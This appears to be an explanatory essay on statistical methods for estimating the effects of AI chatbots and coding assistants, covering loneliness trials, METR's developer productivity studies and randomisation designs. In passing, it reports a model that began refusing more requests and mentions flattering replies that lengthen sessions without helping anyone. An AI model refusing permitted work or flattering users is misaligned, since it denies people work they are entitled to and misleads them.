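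The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day but did not randomly assign how long each person chatted. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28. Those who spent more time chatting were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this does not account for later events. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and chat more as a result.

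Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused the drop.

Adjusting for daily use may also bias the comparison of voice with text. People using either voice were less lonely than people using text, but this result comes from a model that adjusts for daily minutes, which were affected by the assigned version. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who types for six minutes a day is therefore unusually talkative for the text group, while six minutes is ordinary in the engaging-voice group. If talkative people tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal minutes will make text look worse even if both versions have the same effect. This may be why *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative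 AI Risks* describes the same trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned condition.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed this trial alongside more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence in both the trial and the platform data. This agreement suggests that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show that heavy use causes dependence. Users chose how much to use ChatGPT in both settings, so the same selection bias could affect both results.

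### When the lightest users improved most

Woebot is a chatbot that guides people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy and similar methods. In *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Hoffman, Flom and colleagues (2023) sorted 202 users into three groups by their patterns of engagement. The team included staff of the company that makes Woebot. Depression scores run from 0 to 24, and higher scores are worse.

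| Group | People | Use of the app | Depression score at the start | Average fall after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Efficient engagers" | 63 | Lowest | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| "Early utilizers" | 58 | Highest in the first week | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| "Typical utilizers" | 81 | Intermediate | 8.7 | 2.4 |

The group with the lowest use of Woebot improved the most, and its advantage over the typical users was statistically significant. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that these users knew what they wanted from the app and got it quickly. If so, a company would be wrong to treat them as dropouts.

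However, this result doesn't support light use any better than the diabetes analysis supports heavy use. The efficient engagers started with the highest depression scores, so regression to the mean would tend to make their scores fall the most. They also rated themselves as more resilient at the start. The study had no control group to show how much each group would have improved anyway.

The researchers grouped participants using 39 measures of engagement, including how well participants felt they worked with Woebot and how much they had applied its suggestions in daily life. Participants answered some of these questions in week eight, and those whose mood had improved by then may have given the chatbot more credit. If so, improvement partly determined who counted as an efficient engager.

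### Randomising the amount of use

The most direct solution is to assign different amounts of use at random. Suppose a university caps a tutoring assistant at 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day for randomly chosen students, who then average 66, 67 and 67 in the exam. Raising the cap from 10 to 30 minutes adds a point, and raising it to 60 adds nothing more. The analyst has to compare students by their assigned cap, not by the minutes they used. A higher cap makes no difference to a student who would use the assistant for only five minutes a day, so the result mostly reflects students who want to use it a lot.

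Some experiments assign use but don't vary the amount finely enough to show whether more use brings more benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which one group chatted daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, and the other played daily word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among the 183 participants over 21 days. This comparison can't show what an extra half hour of chatting would do. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial this small would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, unless adjusting for earlier measurements made it more precise.

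In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ChatGPT users who were paid to give up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who were paid to give it up for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect of stopping was about the same whatever people's usual daily time, though the heaviest users should have benefited most if every minute of use increased loneliness. This is weak evidence against a causal reading of Fang and colleagues' correlation, because participants estimated their own daily time and the margin of error was about as large as the average effect.

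Researchers can also randomise parts of a programme. *The recent history and near future of digital health* points out that when an app beats its comparator, an ordinary trial often can't show which component or dose was responsible. A factorial trial randomises several components at once. For example, separate coin tosses might decide whether each participant gets reminders and whether they get a human coach, so that about a quarter get both and a quarter get neither. Every participant then helps to estimate both effects. Researchers can randomise how people use an assistant too, as they did with the advice emails in Chile.

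### Randomising the prompts

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person many times. As *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) explains, software decides at random at each of many moments whether to deliver a prompt, and researchers measure an outcome shortly afterwards. They then estimate the excursion effect:

E[ Y(prompt) − Y(no prompt) | available, recent history ]

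Y is the short-term outcome, such as whether the person opens the app within an hour. A person is "available" when it would be suitable for the software to send them a prompt, so someone who is driving is not available.

Suppose an app tosses a coin for each of 200 people every evening for 30 days to decide whether to send them a notification, for 6,000 tosses in all. People open the app on 15% of evenings with a notification and 9% without one, so notifications raise the chance of opening it by 6 percentage points. The researchers can also check whether the effect fades, perhaps from 10 points in the first week to 2 in the last. The coin toss prevents activity bias because it doesn't depend on what kind of day someone is having.

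Researchers have used this design to study notifications from an alcohol-reduction app, among other products. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) extends its statistical methods to trials with several kinds of prompt. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly assigned each participant every day to receive a motivational message from one of five systems, some of which used a language model. Everyone got one message a day, so the study compares kinds of message rather than amounts of use.

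Even if notifications increase use, the extra use may not help. An analyst who divides a notification's effect on walking by its effect on opening the app may overstate the benefit of opening it, because people may read a suggestion to walk on the lock screen and go without opening the app. Randomizing prompts each day also can't show whether they prevent a slow outcome such as diabetes, because over a year every participant has a mixture of days with and without prompts. To test that, researchers would have to assign some people to frequent prompts and others to few for the whole year.

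### Comparing people by what they would do

Statisticians can sometimes learn about the effects of use from a trial that didn't randomise it. One method, principal stratification, sorts people by what they would do under each possible assignment, into strata such as compliers, always-takers and never-takers. Assignment can't change which stratum a person belongs to, so comparing the two randomised groups within a stratum is fair. But researchers see what each person does under only one assignment, which makes it hard to tell who belongs to which stratum.

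In the diabetes trial, the relevant stratum for judging the coaches is people who would have started either programme. If we assume that anyone willing to start the human-led programme would also have started the app, although some people may insist on a human, then all 153 people who started the human-led programme belong to this stratum. Because referrals were random, the AI group should contain about 151 people from the same stratum. The other 20 or so who started the app would not have started the human-led programme, but nobody knows who they are.

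Suppose a fifth of the people in each group who started neither programme met the goal anyway (6 in the human-led group and 2 in the AI group). Among people who would start either programme, the human coaches' success rate is then 53 of 153, or 35%. The app's rate is 24% if all 20 of the unidentified people met the goal and 37% if none did. The app could therefore be anywhere from 11 points worse than the coaches to slightly better, before allowing for chance.

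If instead nobody met the goal without starting, the coaches' rate is 38.6% and the app's is between 25% and 38.4%. Shaywitz's conclusion would then hold for the people in this trial, though the advantage could be tiny.

For amounts of use, the control group is the main obstacle. Joseph (2024), in *Causal Approaches to Quantifying the Role of Engagement*, notes that in trials of text-message programmes, the control group usually has no messages to engage with. Researchers therefore can't tell which of its members would have been keen users. Let p be the share of people who would engage if they had the programme. Then:

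intention-to-treat effect = p × (effect on engagers) + (1 − p) × (effect on non-engagers)

The trial measures the average effect and p, the share of patients who engage, which leaves one equation with two unknowns: the effect on engagers and the effect on non-engagers. If a programme lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average and half the patients engage, the effect could be 20 points on engagers and none on the others, or 12 and 8, or 10 on everyone. Dividing the average effect by take-up assumes that non-engagers get no benefit. This is doubtful for text messages, since a patient can read a reminder to take her pills without replying.

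In *Estimating the impact of engagement with digital health interventions on patient outcomes*, Nelson and colleagues (2021) modified instrumental-variable analysis to allow for an effect on people who would never engage. The modified analysis needs extra assumptions, including a value for a sensitivity parameter, so they reported results for a lower and a higher value. They applied it to two trials of text messages, measuring engagement by how often patients replied.

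| Trial | Outcome | Effect of the programme (95% confidence interval) | Extra effect on engagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | HbA1c, in percentage points | −0.73 (−1.29 to −0.21) | −0.29 to −0.51 |
| VERB | Systolic blood pressure, in mmHg | −10.1 (−17.7 to −2.8) | −1.08 to −3.25 |

The ranges in the last column come from the different assumptions and leave out statistical uncertainty. In the blood pressure trial, the extra effect on patients who engaged is small compared with the overall effect, which suggests that patients who seldom replied also benefited. Standard regression and mediation analysis did not detect any role for engagement in either trial.

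Even a correct estimate of this kind compares two types of patient. People who reply to messages may benefit more because they are better organised, in which case persuading others to reply would not give them the same benefit.

Few trials attempt such an analysis. Elkes, Cro and colleagues (2024), in *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 184 reports of randomised trials with 43,529 participants in total. Of these reports, 140 described how much people used the programme, but only 19 estimated an effect that took engagement into account. Seventeen of the 19 used a per-protocol analysis, despite its selection bias, and two used complier analysis.

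Taking engagement into account changed the estimates only slightly. The average effect went from −0.14 to −0.18 standard deviations in the per-protocol analyses, which lost a third of their participants, and from −0.16 to −0.19 in the complier analyses. Neither complier figure can be distinguished from zero.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in deciding who counts as engaged. Elkes and colleagues found 150 measures of use, and only 37 of the reports they reviewed defined an active user in their methods. One trial might require four modules out of five, and another 30 minutes a week. A complier analysis with a four-module threshold estimates the programme's effect on people who would complete at least four modules if they had access to it. It doesn't show whether completing the fifth would help them.

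## What can be measured when few people will go without AI?

Most of the methods described so far need some people to go without the assistant or use it less. By late 2025, it had become hard to find software developers willing to do so. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran one trial with developers before this became a serious problem and another while it was getting worse.

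### METR's two trials with developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

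The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The unadjusted gap was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

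Because the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, engagement selection bias can't explain the slowdown. The developers also mostly followed the rules. Screen recordings showed that they used AI in about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, which left less for AI to add, and they accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help on smaller or less familiar projects, and that better models might help on these. They also noted that developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to take part.

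That last concern became the main problem in the next trial, which began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
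| Change in time per task when AI was available | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is large, but only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they were paid a third as much as before.

### Why METR called the later data unreliable

METR (2026) found that more developers were declining to join the study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

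Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take 9 hours each and the other four would take 2 hours each.

| Tasks in the trial | Average without AI | Average with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 hours | 6.2 hours | 38% |
| Only the six she is willing to do by hand | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10% |

If the developer holds back the four of her ten tasks that AI would speed up most, the trial will estimate a time saving of 10%. That is correct for the other six, but AI saves her 38% across all ten. A trial also underestimates the saving when the developers keenest on AI stay away, as happened in METR's trial. In comparisons of users with non-users, keen people often bias the result the other way, making an assistant look better.

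Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose a developer has three tasks that would take her 4, 8 and 18 hours without AI, and 3, 6 and 12 hours with it. The averages are 10 hours and 7 hours. If she gives up on the longest task whenever she has to do it without AI, the average without AI falls to 6 hours, and AI appears to slow her down. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR does, corrects this only if they knew in advance which tasks would be long. The trimming method for missing outcomes could limit the error, but it can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

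It is harder to tell which way other problems may have skewed the results. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and had trouble saying how long the original task took. Some produced work of different quality with AI, or took on different kinds of tasks. The pay cut probably made developers choosier too, although METR thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more.

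METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true benefit. This assumes that AI really helps with the missing tasks, and the evidence for that is developers' expectations, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points in the early-2025 trial.

An outside reanalysis gives METR's argument some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI helps. But TFD reported no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

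TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing work by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. This gave a saving of 20%. Half is generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back *some* tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were affected. But if AI helps with the missing tasks more than with anything in the sample, even 20% could be too low.

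### Surveys and an inside look at Anthropic

METR has since used methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. By their median estimates, AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project.

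Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so selection bias could be severe. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR had no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against, so it based that share on ruling out other explanations, such as growth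 in computing power. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### When the control group uses AI too

People who agree to go without an assistant may use another one. This is contamination, and it changes what a trial measures.

Suppose students would score 60 on an assignment without AI, 68 with a popular chatbot and 70 with their university's new assistant. The university gives its assistant to a random half of them, who all use it. In the control group, 90% use the popular chatbot and 10% use no AI, so the group averages 67.2. The trial would therefore measure a benefit of 2.8 points, although the new assistant would raise a student's score by 10 points compared with using no AI.

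The 2.8 points is the right figure for a university deciding whether to buy the assistant for students like these, but it is a poor measure of what AI as a whole does for them. Dividing it by the difference in AI use gives an even worse estimate. All of the offered group use some AI, compared with 90% of the control group, so the estimate becomes 2.8 divided by 0.1, or 28 points. This is wrong because most of the 2.8 points comes from students who switched from one assistant to another, and the difference in use doesn't include them.

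*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run studies of this kind. One expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. The experts suggested lending people restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants could admit to breaking the rules.

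An amnesty helps researchers find out how much contamination there was. Removing the people who broke the rules, as some experts would, brings back selection bias, because those who couldn't resist using AI are probably the ones it helps most.

Even under a strict ban, "without AI" is ambiguous. METR's early-2025 trial let developers use search engines in the no-AI condition, though some search engines use AI. And if participants are already used to AI, a trial measures the effect of losing it rather than of never having had it, as do the studies of chatbot outages. One developer in the later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

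### What other experiments can answer

Researchers can stop developers from holding back tasks by assigning the tasks themselves, but this makes the work less realistic. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI sped developers up by 56% when they wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled a lot of the code the model had been trained on. Assigning tasks also doesn't prevent developers from refusing to take part. Randomising people rather than tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, also keeps developers from choosing which tasks to include, but METR expects that more of them would then refuse to participate.

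Higher pay should bring back some of the developers who won't work without AI, especially if the experiment is short. But paying them gets expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay for the hours that AI would have saved. At $150 an hour, a task costs $300 if it takes 2 hours with AI and $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without it. A short experiment also can't measure slow effects, such as a decline in developers' own skills.

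Paying people to abstain for longer, as in the experiment that offered ChatGPT users $40 a week, could show some of these effects, but only for people who accept the payment. In METR's survey, the median respondent's answers implied they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical, and suggests giving respondents a real chance of losing access for a month. Researchers could then ask everyone how much they would need to be paid to abstain, randomise abstention among those they can afford to pay, and check whether people who ask for more also lose more by abstaining. If so, the average effect on people who ask for more than researchers can pay is probably even larger. For work tools, however, the amount a person asks for may be a poor guide to the benefit, since the employer bears much of the loss.

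A company can more easily withhold a new feature from a random group of users than withhold the whole assistant. These users keep the assistant they already have, so few will refuse to take part or find a way around the restriction. The experiment measures what the feature adds, but the results for separate features can't simply be added up to give the value of the whole assistant. For example, if reminders and a study planner each raise marks by 2 points alone but by only 3 together, adding the separate results would overstate their combined effect by 1 point. Companies also dislike withholding a feature for long, because they have to maintain the old version and give some users a worse product.

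Another option is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

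Nobody had to work without AI, so this design should lose fewer keen users. But it can't show whether either model is better than no AI, and the pilot covers only one task. Researchers could compare each model with the next in this way and multiply the speed-ups. They would still need to compare the first model with no AI, and the speed-ups would have to apply to the same kinds of people and work. The models would also have to stay the same throughout. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a nominally unchanged model had started refusing more requests while the team was planning its study.

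### Comparing users of the same version

Often a company gives a new model to everyone at once, at the same time as a marketing campaign, so it has no control group and can't trust a comparison of before and after. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes using the fact that models don't improve equally at everything. The method rates a model's quality on each kind of task, then weights the ratings by how each person used the assistant in an earlier period:

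quality a person experiences = sum of (share of her use spent on a task × the model's rating on that task)

The analyst subtracts the average for everyone on that version, which removes anything that affected all users equally, such as press coverage. This leaves the difference between people who use the same version for different things. The shares come from an earlier period because people may move towards tasks that the new model does well, in which case later shares would partly be an effect of the model's quality.

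Tribbia tested the method on simulated data for 100,000 users and recovered 81% to 88% of the effect built into the simulation. With current shares instead of earlier ones, it recovered only 62%. Most of the shortfall came from error in measuring people's usual tasks. Correcting for this error brought the main estimate to 102% of the true effect, but it also made a previously accurate estimate for session length about 15% too high.

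The method relies heavily on comparing people with different jobs, such as programmers and novelists, who may need an assistant on different numbers of days whatever its quality. In the simulation, coding quality rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing quality from 2.79 to 3.77. Someone who spends 80% of her use on coding and 20% on writing would go from 3.36 to 4.28, and someone with the opposite mix from 2.93 to 3.90. The method has to rely on differences between such people because the gap between them was there from the start and narrowed only slightly. Adjusting for earlier engagement helps, but Tribbia acknowledges that the method fails if programmers' use was already growing faster for other reasons, which can't be checked with simulated data.

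### Using a chatbot's own randomness

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each reply as an experiment on one person. This requires the company to record a reply the chatbot could have given but didn't, and how likely that reply was relative to the one it gave.

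Suppose a tutoring chatbot drafts two replies to every question, and a coin toss decides which one the student sees. Some drafts give a hint and others give the full answer. Strong students phrase their questions in a way that makes 80% of drafts hints, compared with 20% for weak students. After a full answer, 80% of strong students and 40% of weak ones solve the next problem. A hint raises both figures by 5 points. With equal numbers of questions from each kind of student, the results are:

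| Questions compared | Solved the next problem after a hint | After a full answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77% | 48% | 29 points |
| Only those with one draft of each kind | 65% | 60% | 5 points |

The first comparison mostly reflects which students got hints. In the second, the coin toss alone decided whether a student saw the hint, so strong and weak students are equally common in both groups. If the system favours one draft over the other, the analyst has to weight the results by each draft's probability of being chosen, so the company needs to record those probabilities.

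Analysts can rerun the chatbot repeatedly on the same question to estimate how often it gives a hint. This works only with the same model, instructions and settings. Athey and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against the original replies. Among questions where the reruns produce a hint 30% of the time, about 30% of the original replies should also be hints.

The 5 points is the effect of hints as this chatbot writes them. If its hints tend to be shorter or friendlier than its full answers, the estimate includes the effects of those differences too. That is close to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to steer the chatbot towards hints. A teacher who wants to know whether hints in general help students learn would need to separate the effect of hints from the effects of differences in length and tone. The method also leaves out questions that always get the same kind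 of reply, and because every student is using the chatbot, it can't show whether they would be better off without it.

Companies are most likely to apply these methods to outcomes they already log. Tribbia's outcomes are the number of days people use the assistant, the length of their sessions and whether they leave, all of which measure engagement. A better model might shorten a session by solving in one message a problem that used to take five, while a flattering one might lengthen it without helping anybody. Both methods can use outcomes other than engagement, so a university could link its chatbot's replies to exam marks. But a single reply among hundreds will hardly change a student's mark, so it would be much easier to study an outcome soon after the reply, such as whether the student solves the next problem unaided.
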